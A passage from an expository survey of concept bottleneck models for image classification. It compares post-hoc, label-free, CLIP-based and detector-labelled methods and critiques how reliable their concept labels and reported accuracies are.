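The models for the first three datasets used 170 concepts from Broden, which are too coarse to separate CIFAR-100's classes. The skin models used eight concepts from Derm7pt, another collection of skin images. On HAM10000, the post-hoc CBM performed almost as well as the original network, and its weights made medical sense, with irregular streaks counting towards malignant and regular streaks towards benign. On ISIC, AUC fell substantially, from 0.82 for the original network to 0.74 for the post-hoc CBM, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the two match there too.

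For CUB, the concept examples came from CUB itself, so the post-hoc CBM can be compared with a standard CBM on the same backbone. The standard CBM needed about 20 times as many concept labels to reach similar accuracy. With every training image labelled, it reached 62.9%, about four points more than the post-hoc version.

None of these figures measure whether the concept values match human labels on the target images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried using CLIP's text vectors as concept directions, which requires no example images.

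### Editing the weights

A user can change how a post-hoc CBM treats every image by editing its concept weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with a misleading cue in the training data. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs showed tables with cats.

Setting the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table", and doing the same for the cue in each of the other tasks, raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Also scaling up the class's remaining positive weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rescaling, which may simply make the model more likely to predict "table". Retraining on images like those in the test gave 85.9%, but the edits need no new images. The hybrid version improved less, from 65.7% to 71.3%, because its residual path could still respond to the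 dog.

In a second experiment, 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners edited models for nine such tasks without knowing the misleading cue. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed those that seemed likely to cause errors, which took an average of 34 seconds per task. Accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. People can therefore use concept names to improve a classifier. However, these models took their concept directions from CLIP's text encoder, so the experiment did not test directions learned from labelled images.

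### One network, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much an explanation depends on the borrowed dataset. They explained the same network, which classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using the concept labels of ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using those of Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden.

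Their simplest method fits a sparse linear model that predicts the network's output from the human concept labels. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
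| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

They also applied Bau and colleagues' method, which names a neuron after the concept whose labelled pixels best overlap the image areas where the neuron is most active. About half of 123 neurons received very different names with the two datasets (the main text counts 60, the appendix 69). One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the usual overlap threshold for both names, so neurons that respond to several unrelated things probably explain few of these differences.

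Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned concept activation vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. The vectors classified their concepts well within their own dataset, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

Two directions with a low cosine similarity can still agree on actual images. If two features always rise and fall together, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rank every image the same way, even though their cosine is 0. Testing a direction on labelled images from the other dataset is more informative. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues did this with synthetic shapes in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), and concept accuracy fell from 98% to 77% on images that looked different.

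Another test by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows how poorly the borrowed datasets represent the scene network's training data. They reset the network's last layer and retrained it on each dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer could use all the network's features, yet it matched the original predictions on only 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's. They treat these figures as upper bounds for any explanation that uses named concepts alone. The same test with a CBM on CUB, where the training and test photographs are similar, gave 89.3%.

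### Concepts that are harder than the answer

If an explanation for "bathroom" lists a bathtub, a reader will assume the network detects bathtubs and uses them to recognise bathrooms. This is less plausible if bathtubs are harder for a network to recognise than bathrooms. To compare the two, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted the scores to make rare and common concepts comparable.

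The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species. In the explanations of ten randomly chosen scenes, 36 of the 50 most important concepts (five per scene) scored lower than the scene they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

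However, the comparison favours the classes, because the scene network learned them from a very large dataset, while some of the concept classifiers had just over ten positive examples. The species scores also come from a network trained on birds, while the concept scores come from a linear layer on general-purpose features. Part of the gap therefore reflects scarce concept labels. But scarce labels are normal when concepts come from another dataset, so many concept directions learned this way are likely to be unreliable, whatever the cause.

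### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether 125 people recruited on Mechanical Turk could use explanations of this kind. Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which ones were present, and guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. The interface updated each class's score as they marked concepts. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

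| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The study used only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the network's prediction, so a participant who marked every concept correctly would always have had the right class ranked first. The wrong guesses therefore came from participants' difficulty in recognising the concepts. Results varied widely between participants, with standard deviations above 20 points, so the small advantage over example images may be due to chance.

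Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, where longer explanations matched the network more often. Most participants (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based mainly on preference, since participants' guesses were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8. Most participants knew little about machine learning, so a specialist checking a model might accept a longer list.

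### When the same word looks different

A concept borrowed from another dataset keeps its name, but the rule for detecting it depends on what that dataset's images show. Photographs labelled "bedroom" in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A direction for "bed" learned from Pascal might partly respond to sleeping dogs and give a low value to an empty hotel bed.

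Transfer should be safer when both datasets' images come from similar equipment and show similar subjects. Derm7pt and HAM10000 both contain magnified images of skin lesions, so irregular streaks probably look much the same in both. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a concept dataset that resembles the network's training data, but note that few large datasets have concept labels.

### Adapting concepts to new images

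Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, try to correct a CBM after it meets a new kind of image, using only unlabelled examples. Their method, CONDA, first guesses each image's class. It gets one guess from CLIP's comparison of the image with the class names and another from a linear classifier trained on the original data, and keeps the more confident of the two. It then

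1. adjusts the concept directions so that each class has concept values similar to those it had in the original data;
2. refits the final classifier to the guessed classes;
3. adds a few new directions for concepts that the original list may lack.

One test used Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds and the background is a misleading cue. A post-hoc CBM was 97.8% accurate on images like its training data but only 32.0% accurate, worse than random guessing, when the backgrounds changed. CONDA raised accuracy on the changed backgrounds to 60.7%. On Metashift, another dataset with changed surroundings, CONDA raised accuracy from 84.5% to 93.7%. CLIP's direct predictions were 61.1% and 94.7% accurate on the same images, so the adapted CBM may largely have learned to reproduce them.

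Adjusting the directions helped most with blurred or noisy images. It had little effect when the backgrounds changed, and refitting the final classifier alone then did about as well as all three steps. This makes sense, because the adjustment assumes that each class keeps its usual concept values. If a water bird stands on land, its "water" value should fall, and a direction adjusted to keep that value high would no longer represent water.

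Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead train the concept extractor on both datasets from the start. The source dataset has class and concept labels, and the target dataset has neither. They train a second network, the discriminator, to predict which dataset an image came from based on its concept representation, while training the extractor to make this prediction difficult. The method allows small differences between the two datasets' representations because a concept may be more common in one dataset than the other. For example, brown birds might make up 19% of one and 17% of the other.

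They derive an upper bound on the classifier's error on the target images:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S^c(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\tilde D_S^c, \tilde D_T) + \eta^c + R\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[\|\hat c - c\|_2\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_S^c$ is the error on the source data when the classifier receives the true concepts, $d$ measures how much the concept representations of the two datasets differ, and $\eta^c$ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The last term is a constant $R$ times the average error of the predicted concepts $\hat c$ on the source data.

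When the backgrounds in CUB images changed, the accuracy of existing CBMs fell from about 80% to 66%. Xu and colleagues address this problem and report better results than earlier CBMs and adaptation methods. But their bound limits only the error in the final answer, not concept errors on the target images. Two datasets can have similar concept representations overall even if the model now predicts "black wings" from dark backgrounds. Detecting this error requires human labels for at least some of the target images.

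## Scoring images against concept names with CLIP

A borrowed dataset has labels only for the concepts its annotators chose. CLIP's text encoder accepts any phrase, so a list of concept names and a set of unlabelled images are enough to get a value for every concept in every image. The value is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase.

LaBo and one version of the post-hoc CBM pass these scores straight to the final classifier, so CLIP is the concept extractor. Label-free CBM instead trains a different network to reproduce the scores, so the finished model makes predictions without CLIP.

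### CLIP as the concept extractor

In LaBo, the extractor has nothing to learn. If $x$ is an image's vector and $E$ is a matrix with one row per phrase, the concept values are $xE^\top$. Yang and colleagues train only the final classifier, which computes the class scores as

$$xE^\top \sigma(W)^\top, \qquad \sigma(W)_{y,c} = \frac{e^{W_{y,c}}}{\sum_{y'} e^{W_{y',c}}}.$$

The softmax makes every weight positive and makes each phrase's weights add up to 1 across the classes. "Black wings" can therefore count more for the goldfinch than for the warbler, but it can't have a negative weight for the warbler. Before training, LaBo gives each phrase a higher weight for the class GPT-3 was describing when it wrote the phrase.

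This head start probably explains much of LaBo's advantage when images are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo was on average 11.7 points more accurate than a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors. With four images per class, the two were about equally accurate, and with the full training sets, LaBo was 1.7 points less accurate.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the learned concept directions of their post-hoc CBM with CLIP's text vectors. These vectors have length one, so projecting an image onto them gives the same dot products as in LaBo. Accuracy was 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.0% on CIFAR-100. But the method only works if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, because another network's features lie in a different space. A hospital couldn't use it to turn its own well-tested classifier into a CBM.

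### Training another network to reproduce the scores

Label-free CBM works with any backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues first compute a score for each of the $N$ training images and $M$ concepts:

$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x_i$ is an image and $t_j$ is a phrase. ImageNet has over a million training images, so with about 4,500 concepts the matrix $P$ has more than 4.5 billion entries. At the 7.64 seconds per question that CUB's annotators needed, the same number of human labels would take over a thousand years of non-stop work.

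The concept extractor is a matrix $W_c$ that turns the backbone's features $f(x)$ into $M$ concept values, $W_c f(x)$. The backbone itself doesn't change. For concept $i$, let $q_i$ be the list of the extractor's values for all $N$ images, and let $P_{:,i}$ be the list of CLIP's scores for the same images. Training shifts and scales each list to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then cubes every entry, which turns $q_i$ into a new list $a_i$ and CLIP's scores into a new list $b_i$. It looks for the $W_c$ that makes the two new lists as similar as possible, by minimising

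$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos(a_i, b_i).$$

Without the cubes, each term would be the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Correlation is poorly suited to this because most concepts are absent from most images, so much of the variation in CLIP's scores is among images that don't show the concept. Cubing makes the extreme scores dominate. A score one standard deviation above the mean becomes 1, and a score three standard deviations above it becomes 27. Unlike squaring, cubing also keeps the sign, so a very low score doesn't turn into a high one.

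Oikarinen and colleagues tested this choice on a problem with known answers. Each output neuron of an ImageNet classifier stands for one class, and they tried to identify that class by comparing the neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for all the class names. They found the right name for 15.9% of the neurons with the plain cosine and 87.4% with the cubed version. An existing measure reached 95.0%, but it isn't differentiable, so it can't serve as a training loss.

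After training, the last vocabulary filter drops every concept whose cubed similarity on held-out images is below 0.45. On ImageNet, this removed 82 of 4,462 concepts. The filter removes concepts that the backbone's features can't express, but it keeps concepts that CLIP scores wrongly if the model reproduces those scores accurately.

The last step fits a linear classifier to the standardised concept values, using the same kind of penalty as the post-hoc CBM. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights. Without the penalty, accuracy on ImageNet rises from 72.0% to 74.1%, but each prediction then depends on thousands of small contributions, and the ten largest account for almost none of it. The whole procedure took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics card.

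The researchers showed crowd workers the ten images with the highest value for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts and asked whether the concept's name matched them. Workers agreed in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for neurons of the original network, whose names a program had assigned using CLIP. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each neuron came from. They were stricter with both models but also preferred the CBM. This is an easy test, because a concept can fit its ten best matches and still have unreliable values for the thousands of images with middling scores.

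### Accuracy in 2023 and since

Label-free CBM was the first CBM to handle a dataset as large as ImageNet. The table compares it with the original networks and with versions of those networks whose last layer was refitted to be equally sparse.

| Dataset | Original network | Original with sparse last layer | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
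| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

Newer CBMs are far more accurate on ImageNet. The best in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* reaches 86.4%. Most of this gain comes from better backbones, since that model's backbone scores 87.5% on its own. With a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1%, like the one Oikarinen and colleagues used, the newer method reaches 73.9%, almost exactly what label-free CBM achieved without its sparsity penalty. The version without the penalty is the fairer comparison because the newer method's classifier isn't sparse either.

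The same paper compares several CLIP-based methods with one of CLIP's image encoders as the backbone. Label-free CBM reached 75.4%, LaBo 78.9% and the best of the later methods 79.5%.

### Why a similarity score is not a presence label

Suppose CLIP gives four bird photographs the following made-up scores.

| Photograph | "black wings" | Visible? | "yellow belly" | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
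| Goldfinch from the side | 0.26 | yes | 0.31 | yes |
| Goldfinch from the front, wings hidden | 0.25 | no | 0.31 | yes |
| Yellow warbler | 0.22 | no | 0.30 | yes |
| Crow | 0.24 | yes | 0.27 | no |

All eight scores lie between 0.22 and 0.31, and a concept that is present often scores only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than one that is absent. Scores for the two phrases also fall in different ranges. A cut-off of 0.25 would mark a yellow belly as present in every photograph, including the crow's. A cut-off of 0.285 labels the belly correctly in every photograph but marks black wings as absent in all of them, so each concept needs its own cut-off.

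No cut-off works for "black wings" because the goldfinch with hidden wings outscores the crow, so any cut-off low enough to include the crow also includes the goldfinch. CLIP learned from captions of whole images, and a photograph of a goldfinch matches text about black wings even when the wings are hidden. The score can therefore rise because of the species or anything else that usually accompanies the concept.

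Real CLIP scores also differ in scale between datasets. To filter out concepts that scored too low on the training images, Oikarinen and colleagues needed a cut-off of 0.25 for CIFAR's tiny photographs, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365.

Standardising the scores, as label-free CBM does, puts all concepts on one scale, but zero then means "average for this dataset", not "absent". In the table, the warbler's standardised score for "yellow belly" is only 0.15 because three of the four birds have yellow bellies. In one intervention, Oikarinen and colleagues corrected their model's classification of a strainer as a poke bonnet by changing the value of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0. This makes sense because few photographs show hats, so the average is close to "absent". Setting the value to 0 wouldn't remove a concept that most images share.

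### Concepts from a bank of five million phrases

LaBo and label-free CBM still need training images with class labels. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, use none. They extracted noun phrases from four large collections of image captions and filtered the resulting 20 million down to about 5 million. For each new image, their method

1. retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP vectors are most similar to the image's vector;
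2. finds a weighted sum of these phrases that comes close to the image's vector;
3. predicts the class whose name is most similar to this sum.

If $x$ is the image's vector and the columns of $F$ are the vectors of the retrieved phrases, the second step solves

$$\min_w \; \|x - Fw\|_2^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1.$$

The lasso is a form of linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. It helps here because the concept bank contains many near-duplicates, such as "big cat" and "large feline", and the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other.

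Average accuracy over 12 datasets was 54.3%, compared with 53.7% when CLIP matched images directly to class names. Similar accuracy is expected because the weighted sum approximates CLIP's own image vector. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the small gain comes from replacing an image vector with a sum of text vectors, which lie closer to the vectors of the class names. With a stronger image-text model, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 83.4%, again close to that model's direct predictions (83.9%).

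In one test, replacing the lasso's weights with each phrase's cosine similarity to the image lowered ImageNet accuracy from 62.7% to 14.7%. All 2,048 retrieved phrases are about equally similar to the image, so the weighted sum is probably close to their plain average.

The resulting explanations are hard to use. On ImageNet, the lasso kept about 18% of the retrieved phrases, or roughly 370 per image, but Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing people no more than 32. The weights also don't measure whether a concept is present in the image. For a photograph of an ox, which the model classified as "bullock cart", the phrases with the largest weights were "farmer transports", "popular rural mobile" and "village traffic", while "india daily cattle" had a negative weight. A negative weight only means that subtracting some of that phrase's vector brings the sum closer to the image's vector.

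Yamaguchi and colleagues report that their concepts match the images better than those of label-free CBM and LaBo, but they measured this with a second CLIP model rather than human ratings. They also added up to ten human concept labels per image to the selected phrases for bird photographs and refitted the weights, which raised accuracy by less than one point.

### Using class names instead of CLIP

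A network trained on CLIP's scores also learns CLIP's mistakes, including errors caused by words written in an image. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this by using only the list of class names to connect an existing classifier to a text encoder that has never processed images.

For a given image, let $f$ be the classifier's features and $o_i$ the probability it assigns to class $i$ of $K$. The text encoder turns the phrase "an image of a goldfish", and the same phrase for every other class, into vectors $u_i$. A small network then learns to map $f$ to a vector $\tilde f$ in the text encoder's space by minimising

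$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} o_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \tilde f \cdot u_i,$$

where all vectors have length one. The loss is lowest when comparing $\tilde f$ with the class names gives the same probabilities as the original classifier. Since the targets are the classifier's own outputs, the training images need no labels.

The mapped image can now be compared with any other phrase. If the rows of $C$ are the vectors of the concepts and the rows of $U$ those of the class names, the concept values are $\tilde f C^\top$. The final classifier needs no training either, because the weight of a concept for a class is the similarity of their text vectors, $CU^\top$. The class scores are then

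$$\tilde f\, C^\top C\, U^\top.$$

If $C^\top C$ were the identity matrix, this formula would not depend on the concepts, which is one reason to be careful about treating accuracy as evidence for them.

Across 40 ImageNet classifiers, mapping the features into the text space lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average. Adding the concepts, 20,000 common English words, lowered it by around 2 points for a ResNet-50 and 1 point for the best network. The method reached 53.4% on Places365, compared with 52.7% for the best CLIP-based CBM tested on it. On satellite photographs it reached 94.2%, compared with 88.6% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's concept scores.

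The concept values, however, depend even less on what is visible than CLIP's do. CLIP learned from captions, some of which mention fins or black wings, whereas the only text used in training here is the class names. A photograph of a goldfish gets a high value for "fins" because the text encoder places "fins" near "goldfish", and nothing in the training depends on whether the fins are in the picture.

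In one of the paper's examples, the top concept for a photograph of a dumbbell was "lift arm on the side". The paper treats this as evidence that the classifier associates dumbbells with arms, an association Kim and colleagues had found with concept activation vectors. But a text encoder would probably place "lift arm" near "dumbbell" anyway, so the same explanation could appear for a classifier that ignores arms. Comparing the concept's value for dumbbells photographed with and without an arm would help distinguish the two possibilities.

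### Image-text models for medicine

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that label-free CBM works best in domains where CLIP works well, and they recommend using human concept labels for medical images if any exist. If none exist, one option is to train a CLIP-like model on medical images and text. The best-known example in dermatology is MONET, which Chanwoo Kim and other researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024.

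MONET is based on CLIP. Its developers trained it on over 100,000 pairs of skin images and text from medical articles and textbooks, according to the Allen School report *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). Medical authors often describe what a figure shows, so this text contains terms that are rare in ordinary captions. MONET scores each image by how well it represents a term that a doctor would use in a diagnosis, such as "dome-shaped", "asymmetrical" or "ulcer".

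Board-certified dermatologists checked the results and found that MONET could label concepts accurately. The Allen School describes MONET as performing comparably to models trained on small sets of human concept labels. A 2024 review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, describes it as surpassing such models. The more modest claim is safer because it comes from the developers' own university. Matching those models is still useful because MONET needs no concept labels and can score terms that nobody has labelled.

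MONET's scores aren't presence labels either. In one collection of magnified skin images, the 200 images that scored highest for "blue" averaged 0.95, while the 200 that scored highest for "gel", which doctors apply before taking such pictures, averaged 0.67. Gel may be rarer in that collection, or MONET may score it lower even when it is plainly visible, but the averages don't show which.

Comparing large groups of images is easier than labelling each image correctly. MONET's developers used it to audit ISIC, a dataset of over 70,000 magnified skin images, and found that lesions beside an orange sticker were mostly benign. Doctors often used these stickers with children, who rarely have skin cancer. A classifier trained on ISIC could learn to treat the sticker as a sign of a harmless lesion, which would be dangerous in a clinic that uses stickers on all patients.

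Other groups have since built larger models. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) introduces ConceptCLIP, which covers many kinds of medical image. Each of its 23 million training examples combines an image, a text and clinical concepts from a standard medical vocabulary.

A model can only learn the terms that its training text contains, so more data doesn't necessarily improve concept scores. Derm1M, a newer dermatology collection, has about ten times as many image-text pairs as MONET's. But Marini, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, criticise its descriptions for naming the type of lesion without describing its appearance. Such text can teach a model to recognise melanoma but not an irregular border.

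Marini and colleagues also tested how well existing models describe skin images. Four models, including DermLIP from the Derm1M project, wrote notes from the images alone. The researchers then trained a new image-text model on each set of notes and compared it with one trained on notes filled in from the datasets' own records. The model trained on the records was better at finding the notes that matched an image on all 15 datasets. On Derm7pt, its mean average precision was 0.77, compared with 0.56 for the model trained on DermLIP's notes, which was the best of the four. At sorting lesions into eight types, the model trained on DermLIP's notes did about as well overall as the one trained on the records, and did better on roughly half of the datasets. Notes can therefore be good enough for recognising a disease even when they are unreliable descriptions of the image.

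## Asking detectors and multimodal models what an image shows

We can ask an open-vocabulary object detector or a multimodal chat model directly whether a photograph shows black wings, instead of deriving the label from CLIP's similarity scores. The detector finds the areas of an image that match a phrase, and the chat model answers a question about the image in text. Both produce present/absent labels, which can replace human labels when training a CBM.

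### Turning boxes into labels

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, label training images with a detector called Grounding DINO. Given an image and a list of phrases, it returns boxes, each with the phrase it matched and a confidence score. The phrases come from a language model, prompted as in label-free CBM, and each class $y$ has its own list $S_y$. For a photograph of a goldfinch, the detector receives only the goldfinch list. The label of concept $j$ for image $i$, whose class is $y_i$, is

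$$o_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \in S_{y_i} \text{ and a box for } j \text{ has confidence above } T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is 0.15. The method drops a concept from the vocabulary if it has no box in any training image. This should remove phrases that no image can show, such as "loud music", which a label-free CBM had included.

The extractor learns these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, adjusted because positive labels are rare. Srivastava and colleagues also crop some training images to a randomly chosen box and label the crop with that box's concept alone, so that the extractor trains on a beak without the rest of the bird. A crop around the beak may still show a black cap, which is then labeled absent. Cropping some images had little effect on CUB, where accuracy was 75.7% without cropping and 75.8% with a crop probability of 0.2.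 Using only crops lowered accuracy to 72.3%.

The last step trains a sparse linear classifier that uses an average of five concepts per class, a limit that Srivastava and colleagues propose for comparing CBMs fairly. Under this limit, their model reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet, compared with 53.5% and 60.3% for label-free CBM. Its explanations also relied far less on absent features. Among the top five reasons for each prediction on CUB, only 0.6% were absences, such as "not white stripes above the eyes", compared with 23.1% for label-free CBM. Crowd workers who compared explanations for 200 images slightly preferred the new model's, with an average rating of 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that both are equally reasonable. Individual ratings varied widely.

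The researchers checked the detector's labels against CUB's human labels at three thresholds, averaging over concepts.

| Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.715 | 0.993 |
| 0.15 | 0.716 | 0.969 |
| 0.20 | 0.712 | 0.871 |

At the threshold Srivastava and colleagues used, the detector found almost every concept that people had marked, but about 28% of its positive labels were wrong. Raising the threshold removed boxes without improving precision, so confidence scores in this range did little to distinguish right labels from wrong ones. A detector that marked every queried concept as present would produce a similar pattern, with perfect recall and precision equal to the share of those concepts actually present. The researchers consider the effect of the false positives minimal, based on the model's accuracy and on example images.

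### How the class gets into the labels

The formula for $o_{ij}$ has two conditions. The first depends on the class, and only the second depends on what the photograph shows. For example, the language model might put "black eyes" on the yellow warbler's list but not on the goldfinch's, although both birds have them.

| Photograph | Black eyes visible? | Detector asked? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
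| Goldfinch from the side | yes | no | 0 |
| Goldfinch from the front | yes | no | 0 |
| Warbler from the side | yes | yes | 1 |
| Warbler from behind | no | yes | 0 |

Only a warbler can get the label 1. An extractor that responds to black eyes will be wrong about both goldfinches, while one that recognises warblers and then checks for a visible eye will match every label. Training therefore rewards the extractor for identifying the species, and the final classifier receives information about the species through the "black eyes" value. A user who reads "warbler, because of black eyes" would wrongly conclude that black eyes distinguish the two birds.

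The effect is weaker for concepts on many classes' lists and disappears for those on every list. It is also consistent, since every goldfinch gets the same wrong label. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that random labelling mistakes can cancel each other out, whereas consistent ones distort the learned concept. Restricted queries may also explain some of the accuracy of CBMs trained this way, because labels that contain information about the class make it easier to predict.

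The restriction gives the detector fewer phrases to process and prevents it from mistakenly marking concepts from unrelated classes as present. Without the restriction, a detector that marks concepts as present too readily would fill the labels with false positives.

### Zero or unknown

The multimodal CBM of Shi and colleagues also relies on restricted queries, with a detector called OWLv2. Their main experiments set all unasked concepts to zero. They then compared this with treating unasked concepts as unknown. For one image, let $a_k$ be the label of concept $k$ and $p_k$ the extractor's predicted probability that it is present. The concept loss is

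$$L = -\sum_k m_k \big[a_k \log p_k + (1-a_k)\log(1-p_k)\big].$$

In the zero version, $m_k$ is always 1. In the masked version, $m_k$ is 1 if the detector received the concept for this image and 0 otherwise. If the detector did not receive "black eyes" for an image of a goldfinch, and the extractor correctly gives the concept a probability of 0.9, the zero version adds a penalty of 2.30 and the masked version adds nothing.

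Shi and colleagues trained both versions on ImageNet with the same 4,751 concepts. They tested each model twice, first with all its concept values and then with only the values of concepts the detector had received for that test image.

| Treatment of unasked concepts in training | Accuracy with all values | Accuracy after removing unasked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 81.91% | 86.46% |
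| Left unknown | 81.44% | 80.86% |

With all values in place, the models had nearly the same accuracy, but the masked model gave high values (above 0.5) to an average of 106 more unasked concepts per image. Removing them changed 30.6% of its predictions, so the model was using them.

The rise to 86.46% could not be obtained on a new photograph, because removing the unasked concepts requires knowing which concepts the detector was given, and that list depends on the true class. For a goldfinch, the removal deletes "streaked breast" and everything else that might have supported "warbler" but keeps the concepts written for goldfinches, which gives the model a strong hint about the answer. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the test as a diagnosis of how the models use unasked concepts, not as a way to make predictions.

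The masked model received the same hint but became slightly less accurate. It had probably learned to use some concepts that were not asked about as evidence for the right class, so removing them lowered accuracy more than the hint raised it.

The same dependence on the class affects their intervention experiment. For each test image, they raised the values of all concepts with a positive label and recomputed the prediction. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%, which they take as evidence that the benefit depends on what the concepts mean. But the positive labels can only come from the true class's list, so raising those values also favours the true class. Shuffling removes both this advantage and the concepts' meaning, so the experiment can't separate their effects.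 A person correcting concepts without knowing the class would probably improve accuracy less.

### Checking the labels by eye

Shi and colleagues had people check 453 image-concept pairs from 151 images. Of the concepts that OWLv2 had marked as present, 90.7% were visible. So were 72.9% of a sample of concepts that OWLv2 had not been asked about but to which the model gave high values, which means that setting these to zero would usually have been wrong.

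The sample included only concepts with high values, so the second figure doesn't mean that three quarters of all zeros are wrong. Most of ImageNet's 4,751 concepts are surely absent from any given photograph. The audit doesn't measure how many visible concepts the detector missed, but it does show that a concept that wasn't asked about can't be assumed absent. Shi and colleagues recommend the masked loss when labels are incomplete.

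With masking, each concept gets labels only from images of the classes that list it, which can leave few negative examples. If almost every warbler photograph shows black eyes, nearly all the remaining labels for "black eyes" are positive, and the concept loss does little to penalize an extractor for predicting black eyes everywhere. The extra high values in the masked model could be correct detections, a result of this shortage of negatives, or both. Querying a random sample of concepts from other classes' lists would supply some negatives with a moderate number of extra queries.

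A separate audit tested whether the trained extractor's values match the concept names. For each of 60 CUB concepts, it gave GPT-4o, a multimodal chat model from 2024, the images with the highest values and a random group, without indicating which was which. GPT-4o judged the concept present in 66.7% of the high-value images and 30.8% of the random ones. It identified the high-value group for 76.7% of the concepts, where guessing would give 50%. The values therefore match the concept names only partly.

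### Actions and relations

Detectors are designed to find objects, but some concepts describe what objects are doing. Shi and colleagues tested such concepts on 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset with five human-written captions per image. GPT-4o used the captions to write phrases about activities, interactions, social groups and scenes. For each phrase, it also wrote a false alternative with the same objects, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee" for a photograph of a dog jumping to catch one. Shi and colleagues removed phrases that a still image can't confirm, which left 236 pairs. OWLv2 and GPT-4o then scored both phrases in each pair.

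| Measure | GPT-4o | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| True phrase ranked above false one | 82.6% | 53.8% |
| AUC | 0.897 | 0.541 |
| True phrases marked present | 89.4% | 99.6% |
| False phrases marked present | 19.5% | 97.0% |

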